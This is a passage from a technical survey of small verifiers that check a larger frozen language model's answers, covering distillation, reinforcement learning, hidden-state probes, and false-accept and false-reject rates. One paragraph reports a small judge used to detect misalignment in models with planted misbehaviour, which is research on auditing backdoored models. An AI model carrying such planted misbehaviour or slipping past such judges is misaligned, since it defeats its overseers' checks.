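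The distilled verifier began as a copy of TMAX-9B, so it was as large as the model it checked. To collect training data, the agent attempted 244 difficult tasks three times each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared pairs of the proposed commands. For each pair, Sol wrote a short rationale, rated both commands from 1 to 10 and named a winner or a tie. The copy learned to reproduce the rationales, ratings and verdicts from 117,631 comparisons. There was no answer key for individual commands, so the training data could not be used to identify the teacher's wrong judgments, as ThinkPRM's filter does.

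The main test had 98 tasks, with three runs of each.

| Verifier | How it picked a command | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ran the only command proposed | 50.0% |
| Untrained copy | Chose from the whole list | 51.0% |
| Untrained copy | Rated each command alone | 52.4% |
| Untrained copy | Compared pairs | 54.8% |
| Distilled copy | Compared pairs | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Chose from the whole list | 68.0% |

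Sol's result shows that the agent often proposed a good command but couldn't pick it out. Distillation closed only 2.4 points of the 13.3-point gap between the untrained copy and Sol. However, Sol ranked whole lists to save money, while the copies compared pairs. Choosing from a list was the untrained copy's worst method, so Sol might also have done better with pairs. When both chose from lists, the gap was 17 points.

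The 2.4 points amount to seven more successful runs out of 294. Kang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 12.9 points for the distilled copy's gain over no verifier, and −0.7 to 10.2 for the untrained copy's. The distilled copy probably helps, but whether it helps more than the untrained one is much less certain. Distillation added similar amounts with agents and verifiers of 4 billion parameters (2.4 points) and 27 billion (3.1 points). But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of 89 tasks, the agent succeeded in 26.6% of runs with the distilled 9-billion-parameter copy, 27.3% with the untrained one, and 21.7% with no verifier.

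The copy learned to imitate its teacher, Sol. On 21 tasks kept out of training, it agreed with Sol about the best command 57.8% of the time, up from 38.5% before distillation. This 19-point rise in agreement came with a rise of two points in success on the main test. Some of the new agreement may have been on choices that mattered little, since several commands can be equally good.

GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, reviewed the remaining disagreements and counted 1,810 clear verifier failures, down from 3,328 before distillation. Two-thirds of these failures concerned what a command would do or whether it could run. They suggest that the distilled verifier still lacked knowledge of the software and the machine's current state, which a small model may not learn from short written comparisons. The counts are only a rough guide because Terra may share some of Sol's biases.

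### Distilling verdicts without the reasoning

Kang and colleagues also trained verifiers to output only "A" or "B". They removed Sol's reasoning from the training data, leaving 113,728 bare preferences. The table gives the share of successful runs on the 98 tasks, with eight proposals per step.

| Size of agent and verifier | No verifier | Untrained, with reasoning | Untrained, preference only | Distilled, with reasoning | Distilled, preference only |
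|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.8% | 41.5% | 38.1% | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| 9 billion | 50.0% | 54.8% | 56.1% | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| 27 billion | 71.1% | 73.1% | 71.8% | 76.2% | 74.1% |

Preference-only verifiers did better than those trained with reasoning at 9 billion parameters and worse at the other two sizes. The reversal is probably noise. The differences were four to ten runs out of 294, and there is no obvious reason why reasoning would hurt only the middle size. With four proposals per step, the 9-billion-parameter verifiers did slightly better with reasoning too.

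Training on the teacher's full reasoning apparently added little beyond training on its preferences alone. Training on preferences raised success by 3.4, 3.1 and 2.4 points at the three sizes, and training on full reasoning raised it by 2.4, 2.4 and 3.1 points. The preference-only verifiers were also cheaper, cutting the estimated cost of a run by 21% to 47%.

This result may not generalise far, for two reasons. The verifiers' reasoning was at most 160 tokens long, whereas ThinkPRM's chains run to about a thousand, which leaves room to work through a calculation. The task also depends heavily on knowing what commands do, and a verifier that lacks this knowledge can't make up for it by writing more. Sampling five responses per comparison should help if the reasoning errors are random, but it lowered the distilled copy's success from 57.1% to 53.4%. Averaging over more chains did help in GenRM's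 mathematics tests.

Training on bare verdicts can also pass on a teacher's errors, because a bare verdict includes nothing to show whether it is wrong. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, had frozen teachers of about 7 or 8 billion parameters choose the most plausible child of a named parent from a list, and trained 0.6-billion-parameter students on the choices. After a program matched the students' answers to the list of names, they agreed with the teachers' choices more than 97% of the time, whether or not those choices were correct. Students trained on labels that were 75% accurate scored 74%, and those trained on labels that were 91% accurate scored 89%. These students answered questions instead of checking answers, and they were tested on the questions they had trained on, so the near-perfect copying is partly memorisation.

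A developer who doesn't need to read the explanations should therefore train a verdict-only verifier first, then test whether a verifier trained to reason does better. Reasoning is more likely to be worth adding for problems that take several steps to check.

### Scoring the reasoning given the answer

An *inverse reasoning model* starts from the answer and predicts the reasoning that led to it. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) uses one mainly to produce training data for solvers, but it also works as a verifier. Given a question, an answer and the frozen model's reasoning, the inverse model computes the average log-probability of the reasoning's tokens. A high average means the reasoning is the kind the inverse model would generate for that answer. The check takes a single pass through the inverse model, which doesn't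 have to generate any text.

At first, Korman trained the model only to predict reasoning that had led to right answers. The model tended to ignore the answer, probably because the reasoning was so much longer. Korman therefore added a second term to the loss:

loss = −log *q*(reasoning | question, answer) + max(1 − (*L*<sub>right</sub> − *L*<sub>wrong</sub>), 0).

Here *q* is the probability that the inverse model assigns, and *L*<sub>right</sub> and *L*<sub>wrong</sub> are the average log-probabilities per token of reasoning that led to right and wrong answers. The second term penalises the model unless *L*<sub>right</sub> exceeds *L*<sub>wrong</sub> by at least 1. Training uses labels from an answer key and no outside teacher.

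Both the frozen model and the verifier were versions of Qwen3-0.6B. They were tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The frozen model produced 32 answers per puzzle. On puzzles with both right and wrong answers among the 32, the verifier chose a right one 96.9% of the time, while the most common answer was right 75.3% of the time. The verifier's advantage came mostly from puzzles where right answers were in the minority. On those, it chose a right answer 93% of the time, compared with 39% for the most common answer.

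However, a few lines of code can check a Countdown answer, so a language model is unnecessary there. On GSM8K, where checking is harder, the verifier's lead over voting was within the noise (76.5% against 75.4%). Korman points out that a Countdown answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which reveals much more about the solution than the single number in a GSM8K answer. The method may therefore work best where answers are long and detailed. It also needs the frozen model's full reasoning, which a commercial provider may hide.

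### Reading the frozen model's hidden states

LiLaVe needs even closer access to the language model, because it uses the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that one layer computes for one token. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) took hidden states from five layers of Llama 3.1 8B at the last 16 tokens of its answer. A set of decision trees, far smaller than any language model, used each of these 80 hidden states to estimate the probability that the answer was right, and LiLaVe averaged the estimates. The researchers trained the trees on about 5,000 answers per benchmark, labelled with an answer key.

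AUC measures how often a verifier scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. LiLaVe's AUC was between 0.78 and 0.93 on five mathematics tests. It beat one 8-billion-parameter verifier on four of the tests and another on two, although each of the larger verifiers was trained on more than 250,000 examples. The comparison somewhat favours LiLaVe, because it was trained on Llama's own answers, usually to the same type of question as the test, while the larger verifiers were trained on other models' solutions.

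LiLaVe may partly be detecting how hard a question is. Hidden states at the first token of an answer already predicted success better than chance, before the model could have made a mistake. Recognising hard questions helps a system decide when to withhold an answer, but not which of several answers to the same question to choose. This may be one reason that, with many samples, picking LiLaVe's top-scored answer did worse than a simple majority vote.

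Customers who can use a frozen model only through a paid interface generally can't read its hidden states. They may be able to have an open model read the finished answer and use the open model's hidden states instead. Piotrowski and colleagues report promising results from a first trial of this approach. For developers who have the weights, LiLaVe takes little compute and is a baseline that any distilled verifier should outperform.

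### Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts

A verifier can also learn to reason without a teacher's chains. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own chain and verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict matches the known label. Most of the recent work uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same example. The *advantage* of an attempt is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

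Suppose a verifier judges one answer eight times and gets the verdict right six times, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, the verifier learns nothing from the example.

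Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in this way, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions that the models had written themselves. They then had the models judge solutions by a different 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, from 59.8% to 65.7% for the 3-billion-parameter one, and from 64.5% to 69.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The smallest verifier's improvement is one of the clearer cases of a small model learning to check a larger one without distillation. These figures don't include false-accept and false-reject rates, so we can't tell from them how many errors the verifiers would catch.

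Training the same models to solve problems made little difference to the smallest one's checking (45.9%) and lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's to 55.2%. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's to 68.8%, nearly as high as training it to check did. At least the two smaller models, then, needed to be rewarded for checking to get much better at it.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) applies the same idea to preferences, with a reward of +1 for choosing the better of two responses and −1 otherwise. To test whether reasoning helps, it also trains a second set of verifiers from the same models, on the same data, to choose without reasoning. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses, reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter verifier's score from 79.5% to 90.0% and the 32-billion-parameter verifier's from 90.9% to 98.3%. Over the whole benchmark, it added only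 2.0 points for the smaller verifier and 0.8 for the larger, and it lowered the smaller verifier's score on safety questions from 85.5% to 80.7%.

Both verifiers started from models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they had learned to reason from a teacher, but not to check. Some of the labels also came from GPT-4o, and the reward would reinforce its mistakes.

Rewarding a verifier only for right verdicts doesn't train it to express doubt. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, rate each of two answers from 0 to 10. They converted a rating *v* into a probability *p* = 0.1 + 0.08*v*, and gave a reward of log *p* if the answer was right and log(1 − *p*) if it was wrong. A rating of 10 gives a reward of −0.1 for a right answer and −2.3 for a wrong one, while a rating of 5 gives −0.7 either way. If an answer has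 a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is highest when *p* is 0.7, which is a rating of 7.5. This trains the verifier to give ratings that reflect its estimate of the chance that each answer is right. Because it rates both answers, it can also indicate that both are wrong.

This verifier was trained on Qwen3-8B's answers, but Garg and colleagues also used it to check Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large. The system generated more answers only when the verifier rated the existing ones as wrong. On the 2025 AIME, it reached 77% accuracy with a quarter fewer tokens than majority voting.

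No study here compares reinforcement learning with distillation on the same verifier and the same data. In *Critique to Verify*, which used both in sequence, only reinforcement learning raised the verifiers' performance above that of a majority vote. With an answer key, reinforcement learning can correct a verifier that repeats a teacher's misjudgment. It takes more computation because the verifier has to write new chains throughout training. A model that never reaches the right verdict learns nothing, and the reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasons. If there is no answer key, as with Mid-Harness's commands, a teacher's judgments may be the only practical source of labels.

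### The main studies compared

The results in the last column use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. "None" means the verifier learned from labels without a teacher's written reasoning.

| Study | Teacher | Verifier | Checked model | Source of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRR | None | 0.8 billion, scoring | Llama 3, 8 billion; GPT-4 | Answer key | Accuracy 72.5% → 81.8% (Llama 3); 86.1% → 87.9% (GPT-4) |
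| *Generative Verifiers* | Gemini 1.0 Pro (size undisclosed) | 9 billion, reasoning | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Answer key | GSM8K accuracy 73% → 93.4% |
| ThinkPRM | QwQ, 32 billion | 14 billion, reasoning | 32 billion (physics test) | Human step labels | 8 points above a scoring verifier |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol (size undisclosed) | 9 billion, preference with reasoning | 9 billion | Teacher's preferences | Task success 50.0% → 57.1% (untrained verifier: 54.8%) |
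| Korman | None | 0.6 billion, inverse | 0.6 billion | Answer key | Right choice on Countdown 96.9%, against 75.3% for voting |
| Piotrowski and colleagues | None | Decision trees on hidden states | 8 billion | Answer key | AUC 0.78 to 0.93 |
| Chen and colleagues | None | 1.5 billion, reinforcement learning | 7 billion | Answer key | Verdict accuracy 45.6% → 62.3% |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | None for checking | 7 billion, reinforcement learning | Various | Existing preference data and GPT-4o | 90.0% on reasoning questions, against 79.5% without written reasoning |
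| Garg and colleagues | None | 8 billion, reinforcement learning | 32 billion | Answer key | 77% on AIME 2025 with 25% fewer tokens than voting |

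## Measuring which errors the verifier catches

Most results in the table above are accuracies, which don't show how many of the frozen model's errors the verifier accepts. To measure this false-accept rate, a developer needs questions with known answers and must keep those answers from the verifier.

### A test with hidden answers

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, call this kind of test a "wind tunnel". In ordinary use nobody knows which answers are right, so false accepts go unnoticed. In the test, the verifier still works without the true answers, but the experimenter has them and can count its mistakes. The procedure has five steps:

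1. Collect questions with known answers, similar to those the system will face. None of them should appear in the verifier's training data.
2. Have the frozen model answer them, with the same prompt and settings as in ordinary use.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known one.
4. Give the verifier each question and proposed answer, and record whether it accepts. Fix the acceptance threshold beforehand, using other questions.
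5. Calculate the false-accept rate from the wrong answers and the false-reject rate from the right ones. Count outputs without a usable verdict separately.

Step 1 needs new questions, not just new answers to questions the verifier was trained on. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used explanations written by GPT-4o to train judge models to pick the right answer from a pair. They counted a choice as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders. The best 24-billion-parameter judge scored 81.3% on new answers to its training questions, but 71.1% on new questions from the same collection.

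The right and wrong answers should both come from the frozen model, or the verifier may tell them apart by style. RewardBench pairs responses from different models, and on that benchmark the 8-billion-parameter judge Skywork-Critic came within 4 points of its 70-billion-parameter version. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had the same two judges choose among ten responses from a single model. The large judge achieved 18% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have made over the model's default response, and the small judge achieved only 4%.

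When most answers are right, a program that accepts every answer can score a higher accuracy than a useful verifier. For example, if a frozen model gets 1,900 of 2,000 questions right, a program that accepts every answer is 95% accurate but catches none of the 100 errors.

| | Accepts everything | Useful verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected (of 1,900) | 0 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 100 | 30 |
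| Correct verdicts | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 5.0% | 1.6% |

The useful verifier removes two-thirds of the errors from the accepted answers but has lower accuracy than the other verifier. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, is higher, at 82.5% compared with 50%. Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a verifier mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, so a developer should also report both error rates.

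Each rate also needs an interval, because a test of an accurate model contains few errors. Rajput and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. If a share *p* of *n* answers are false accepts, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

In the example, the false-reject rate is 5%, with an interval of 4.1% to 6.1%. The false-accept rate is 30%, with a wider interval of 22% to 40% because it is estimated from only 100 wrong answers. A verifier that catches all 20 errors in a small test could still have a false-accept rate of 16%. The formula also assumes independent answers, so the interval is probably too narrow if a developer samples several answers per question.

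These rates depend on both the verifier and the frozen model whose answers it checks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises developers to report both rates with intervals, and not to assume without justification that rates measured on one model's answers hold for another's.

### How question difficulty and model strength change the rates

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the rates vary. They used 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Fourteen open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o each answered every question 64 times. Each model then checked a sample of answers from all 15 models, with four right and four wrong per question where possible. The verifiers were prompted to explain their judgment and then give a verdict. They were general-purpose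 models, and none had been trained by distillation to check answers.

This sampling yields enough errors to study but changes the mix. A question that a model gets wrong four times in 64 contributes as many wrong answers as one it gets wrong 32 times. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but less useful for predicting how many errors a particular system would miss.

Verifiers recognised correct answers more reliably on easier questions, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend with difficulty. This is probably because verifiers often solve the question themselves and compare answers. In 39% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard question, its explanation contained a mistake in its own solution. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to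 Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the needed colour. GPT-4o got 1/5 and rejected a correct answer from a 3-billion-parameter model.

The strength of the model being checked had the largest effect on how many errors a verifier caught. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B as verifier accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from questions that every model got wrong at least once, so the gap is not simply due to the stronger model's errors being on harder questions. Most verifiers accepted over 70% of right answers whichever model wrote them, and nearly all of those from the strongest models.

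Stronger models made fewer careless errors, such as contradicting themselves, making arithmetic mistakes or leaving out the final answer. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the probability that the sum is even is 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, then counted an odd case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o missed the case where both people pick 2, and reached 25/36 through otherwise consistent steps. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer, even though it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama's.

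A verifier's own ability to solve problems helped most on questions of medium difficulty. The table gives approximate figures for mathematics. Difficulty is measured by the average success rate of all 15 models.

| Average success rate | Verifiers' own success rates | Balanced accuracy as verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B 40%, Qwen3-32B 60% | About 70% for both |
| 40–50% (medium) | A weaker verifier 50%, Qwen3-32B 80% | 70% and 75% |
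| 90–100% (easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both near 100% | About 10 points apart |

On easy questions, two verifiers that both solve nearly all of them may still differ in how well they spot another model's mistakes. On hard questions with few options, a verifier that solves the question itself and accepts only matching answers can do worse than guessing. Suppose each question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones because they match its own choice. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing.

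Two Qwen3 verifiers, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, were set to reason at length before giving a verdict. They did catch more errors on easy questions than on hard ones, but they too caught fewer errors from stronger models.

Developers can split their own results by difficulty without a panel of 15 models. Zhou and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model answer each question eight times and measured how much its answers varied:

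difficulty = −(sum over distinct answers of *p* log *p*) / log 8,

where *p* is the share of attempts that gave each answer. The score is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all differ. If four attempts give one answer, two give another and the last two each give something else, it is 0.58. The main findings on difficulty held with this measure too.

### One verifier, increasingly capable models

Rajput and colleagues studied *cascades*, in which a cheap model answers every question and a more capable one checks the answers and replaces those it rejects. They used GPT-4o mini as the verifier throughout and had it check Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on 300 GSM8K problems. The verifier's false-accept rate was 12% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters (interval 8% to 17%) and 55% for the model with 14 billion (44% to 66%). The differences in this rate among the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion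 parameters were within noise.

The trend agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding, but the size of the rise is less certain. The 32-billion-parameter model had 67 answers (22%) marked wrong, which is surprisingly many for school arithmetic. TinyGSM's much smaller solver and verifier got 81.5% of answers right on the same benchmark. The marking program required an exact match with the known answer, so it may have marked some right answers wrong because of their format. If GPT-4o mini correctly accepted those answers, they would count as false accepts. This would inflate the false-accept rate most for the strongest models, which have many right answers to mismark and few real errors. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by rechecking apparent errors with other programs and language models. In any test of this kind, a person should read a sample of the supposed false accepts before relying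 on the rate.

The next experiment kept the checked model fixed, at 7 billion parameters, and varied the verifier. On 200 hard competition problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, GPT-5 mini 9% and GPT-4.1 5%. The intervals for the two stronger verifiers overlap, but both are well below GPT-4o mini's.

GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. By Rajput and colleagues' figures, it rejected about 74 of the 78 wrong answers and 18 of the 122 right ones, a false-reject rate of about 15%. About 96% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 61% of all answers before checking. Rajput and colleagues stress the cost of sending nearly half of the questions to an expensive model, but that cost was high mainly because the cheap model made so many mistakes.

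A stronger verifier helped much less in Zhou and colleagues' tests. When the checked model was strong, GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B both raised accuracy by 10 points at most. The two studies' results probably differ because GPT-4.1, in the other study, was much better at math than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 it checked, while GPT-4o had little advantage over some of the models it checked. On one set of problems, GPT-4o scored 95.2% and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 93.8%.

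### Error rates calculated through the verifier

Counts of how often a verifier accepts and rejects answers are easy to collect once a system is in use, but they can be misleading, as Rajput and colleagues showed. They ran a cascade with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The verifier's estimate of the share of delivered answers that were wrong stayed near 3%, while the true share, calculated from the known answers, ranged from 14% to 32%.

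The estimate was low because the verifier had already accepted most of the delivered answers. Running it again mostly repeats the first verdict, so the estimate misses wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

The rise to 32% came when Rajput and colleagues tried to improve the cheap model. After each round, they fine-tuned it on a teacher's answers to the questions where the verifier had rejected the cheap model's answers. They tried models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as teachers. Every version got worse, and further rounds eventually drove the error rate to 100% as training broke the format of the answers. Some of the measured rise may therefore reflect broken formatting rather than weaker mathematical ability. Each training run also used a single random seed, so the course of the decline could differ on a repeat, but the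 gap between 3% and at least 14% is much too large to be explained by the choice of seed. The comparisons between verifiers and model sizes involved no training, so the choice of seed doesn't affect them in the same way.

Even a successful loop of this kind would have trouble with the errors that the verifier accepts, because they never become training examples. Let *q* be the cheap model's initial error rate and *f* the false-accept rate. A share *q*(1 − *f*) of all answers are errors that the verifier catches, and a share *qf* are errors that it accepts. Suppose training eventually removes all the caught errors, and each point removed also removes γ points of the accepted ones, because the model improves in general. The remaining error rate is then

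*qf* − γ*q*(1 − *f*).

Rajput and colleagues tested this in a simulation with simple classifiers, and the loop improved the model. At the start, *q* was 43.8% and *f* was 76.4%, so accepted errors made up 33.4% of all answers. Training reduced this to 24.9% (a γ of about 0.83), while the verifier's own estimate was 4.6%. When the loop also trained on accepted answers as if they were correct, accepted errors still made up 29.6%. The simulation included a region where the verifier accepted everything, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how large the effect is in language models.

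A frozen model doesn't learn from its verifier, so it can't deteriorate in this way. The problem returns if a developer uses the verifier's verdicts as labels to train the model's successor.

### A small verifier and a much stronger model

None of these experiments tests a small distilled verifier on a much larger model. Zhou and colleagues prompted general-purpose models, many of them larger than the models they checked. Rajput and colleagues prompted OpenAI models of undisclosed size to check cheaper models. The results are still discouraging for small verifiers, because the most capable models made the errors that were hardest to catch. If a 72-billion-parameter verifier accepts 83% of a 32-billion-parameter model's errors, there is little reason to expect an untrained 1-billion-parameter verifier to do better.

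With a false-accept rate that high, the verifier would add little. Suppose the frozen model is right 90% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers. At a false-accept rate of 83%, the verifier gain is 1.2 points. If training lowered the rate to 50%, the gain would be 4.5 points.

The best reason for optimism is that a verifier can train on the stronger model's own errors. Singh and colleagues tested this with judges of 8 and 24 billion parameters, training one set on answers from older, weaker models and another on answers from newer, stronger ones, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. All the judges trained on weaker models' answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on stronger models' answers than on weaker models' answers to the same olympiad-style questions. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised scores on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

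The average loss was 3.6 points, and training on the newer answers roughly made up for it, with an average improvement of 4.1 points. But the same models lost 3.5 points on average before any training as judges, so most of the loss came from the answers being harder to judge rather than from out-of-date training.

Judges trained only to imitate GPT-4o's correct judgments improved by at most 2.0 points, while those also trained to prefer its correct judgments to its incorrect ones improved by 4.0 to 7.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, a test of mostly factual knowledge, both the losses and the improvements were smaller. The judges always compared one right answer with one wrong one, so the study reports no false-accept rates.

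*SAFE* (2026), which trained a verifier for questions that require combining several facts, also supports training on a particular model's errors. Its results suggest that artificial errors cover a broad range of mistakes and that targeted refinement helps the verifier learn the model's specific failures. The verifier also remained useful for stronger models than those in the main experiments, such as GPT-5.4 mini. So training on the frozen model's errors can probably narrow the gap, but nobody has measured by how much for a verifier many times smaller than the model.

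### New subjects

Early fine-tuned judges did poorly outside their own tests. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined four judges of 7 to 13 billion parameters, trained on judgments by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or people. JudgeLM-7B scored 82.4% on its own test, close to GPT-4's 84.2%, but 48.7% on conversations with several turns, where GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

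The judges seem to have learned to recognise good style. In one set of tests, where the worse response was more fluent or detailed, JudgeLM chose correctly only 23% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. Huang and colleagues also trained a small DeBERTa classifier on JudgeLM's data, and it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, so a high score there evidently didn't require much understanding.

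GPT-4 was a strong baseline, however. A developer who can run only a small verifier needs to know whether training improves it. In *JudgeBench* (2024), many fine-tuned judges scored below chance, but the Skywork judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters beat prompted versions of the same base models by 12.6 and 5.1 points. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter verifier that checks the actions of simulated household agents. The verifier helped on unfamiliar tasks only after fine-tuning.

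Newer results on transfer are mixed. ThinkPRM, trained on mathematics, did well in physics and programming. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trained verifiers to judge whether a formal-logic version of a statement keeps its meaning, then tested them on six new datasets. A generative verifier had an AUC of 0.96 on familiar material and between 0.83 and 0.96 on five of the new datasets, but only 0.64 on the other. A scoring verifier that judged whole outputs fell from 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.58, little better than guessing. This suggests generative verifiers transfer better, although the errors in the new datasets were artificial.

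Transfer also depends on how similar the subjects are. *SIFT* (2026) detects whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer, which is a different task from checking correctness. Its AUC was 0.75 to 0.78 on the type of question it had trained on, but fell to 0.62 or 0.63 when transferred between school and competition mathematics, and to about 0.60 between school mathematics and common-sense questions. The small verifiers in *HSRM* (2026), which need access to the frozen model's hidden states, trained only on easier mathematics and came close to a 7-billion-parameter verifier on olympiad problems.

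Verifiers may transfer to unfamiliar models more easily on simple tasks. *PromptPort* (2026) trained a verifier to choose among several models' attempts to extract data from text. Its F1 score was 0.874 or 0.884 when two of the six models were left out of training, versus 0.890 with all six. The test also included the four familiar models, so the loss on the two unfamiliar ones may be larger than these averages suggest.

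Tests in 2026 showed how narrow a judge with only 2 billion parameters can be. The judge, a fine-tuned Gemma 2, scored text for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour contrary to what developers intend, and did not check whether answers were right. After training on a first set of about 1,800 examples of secure and insecure code, it was slightly better than a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, at distinguishing two 12-billion-parameter models by their replies to everyday safety questions. One of those models had been trained on insecure code and the other on secure code. When judging code, however, the judge missed a type of vulnerability that was absent from its training examples.

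A second test gave the judge to an AI agent investigating versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with planted misbehaviour. The judge had trained on another 413 examples, scored by Claude Sonnet 4.5, that covered four kinds of misbehaviour. In small early runs, it appeared to raise the agent's success rate from 48% to 60%, but the overall benefit disappeared with more runs. With 25 runs for each kind, the judge clearly helped with one kind from its training and clearly hurt with another, which the agent had already handled well without it. An average across all kinds would have hidden this harm. For two kinds outside its training, the differences were within the noise.

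*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) found a similar problem when verifiers supplied the training signal for models that answer questions about images. One verifier raised accuracy on new mathematical questions from 65% to 73%. On a test covering many university subjects, the same method improved results on the training questions by 3.8 points but lowered them on new questions by 0.8 points. A developer should therefore measure both error rates in every subject where the verifier will be used, and send answers in untested subjects to a person or stronger model until there are enough graded examples.

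### A small sample graded independently

A test before release can't show what happens when users start asking different questions or the provider replaces the frozen model with a new version. Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly grading a small sample of answers without using the verifier's judgment. The sample should include accepted answers, because those contain the errors nobody has noticed.

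The sample of accepted answers doesn't have to be large. If a grader finds 28 errors in 200 randomly chosen accepted answers, the estimated error rate is 14%, with a confidence interval of 10% to 19%. A sample of that size would have been enough to show that the 3% estimate in Rajput and colleagues' experiment was wrong.

Grading samples of both accepted and rejected answers gives an estimate of both error rates. Suppose a system handles 10,000 answers in a month and the verifier accepts 8,200. A grader checks 200 accepted answers and finds 15 wrong, then checks 200 rejected answers and finds 156 wrong. At those rates, the verifier accepted about 615 wrong answers that month and rejected about 1,404, for a false-accept rate of 30%. It also rejected about 396 of 7,981 right answers, a false-reject rate of 5%. The grader should not see the verdicts, and should decide using a calculation, a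 source document or expert knowledge, because another language model could make the same mistakes as the verifier.

Between these checks, the verifier's acceptance rate can still provide a rough estimate of the frozen model's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects such estimates with the two error rates from a sample graded by people. If *s* is the share of answers accepted, *t* the share of right answers accepted and *f* the false-accept rate, then

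accuracy = (*s* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

In the example, *s* is 82%, *t* is 95% and *f* is 30%, so the estimated accuracy is 80%. If acceptance fell to 75% the next month, the estimate would be 69%. The interval should reflect the uncertainty in the graded sample as well as in the month's answers, and it becomes very wide when *t* and *f* are close together. The correction also assumes that *t* and *f* have not changed. A more capable frozen model would probably raise *f*, so the estimate for a new version needs a newly graded sample.

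## Testing whether the verifier shares the larger model's blind spots

A high false-accept rate shows that a verifier misses many of the frozen model's errors, but not why. An error may be too subtle for the verifier to find, or the verifier may make the same error itself. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the frozen model adds 20% to $40 and gets an original price of $48 instead of $50. A verifier that also undoes discounts this way will get $48 and accept the answer. In the two-primes problem from the previous section, however, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve, so it had overlooked a gap in the argument rather than made the same mistake.

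If the verifier missed an error because it was subtle, a stronger verifier or a longer check may find it. But if the verifier shares the frozen model's error, a longer check will probably repeat the faulty reasoning, and the verifier needs evidence from another source. Training the verifier on reasoning distilled from the frozen model could also add to the errors they share.

### A test that separates shared errors from subtle ones

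The test compares how often the verifier accepts the frozen model's errors with how often it accepts equally hard errors from unrelated models:

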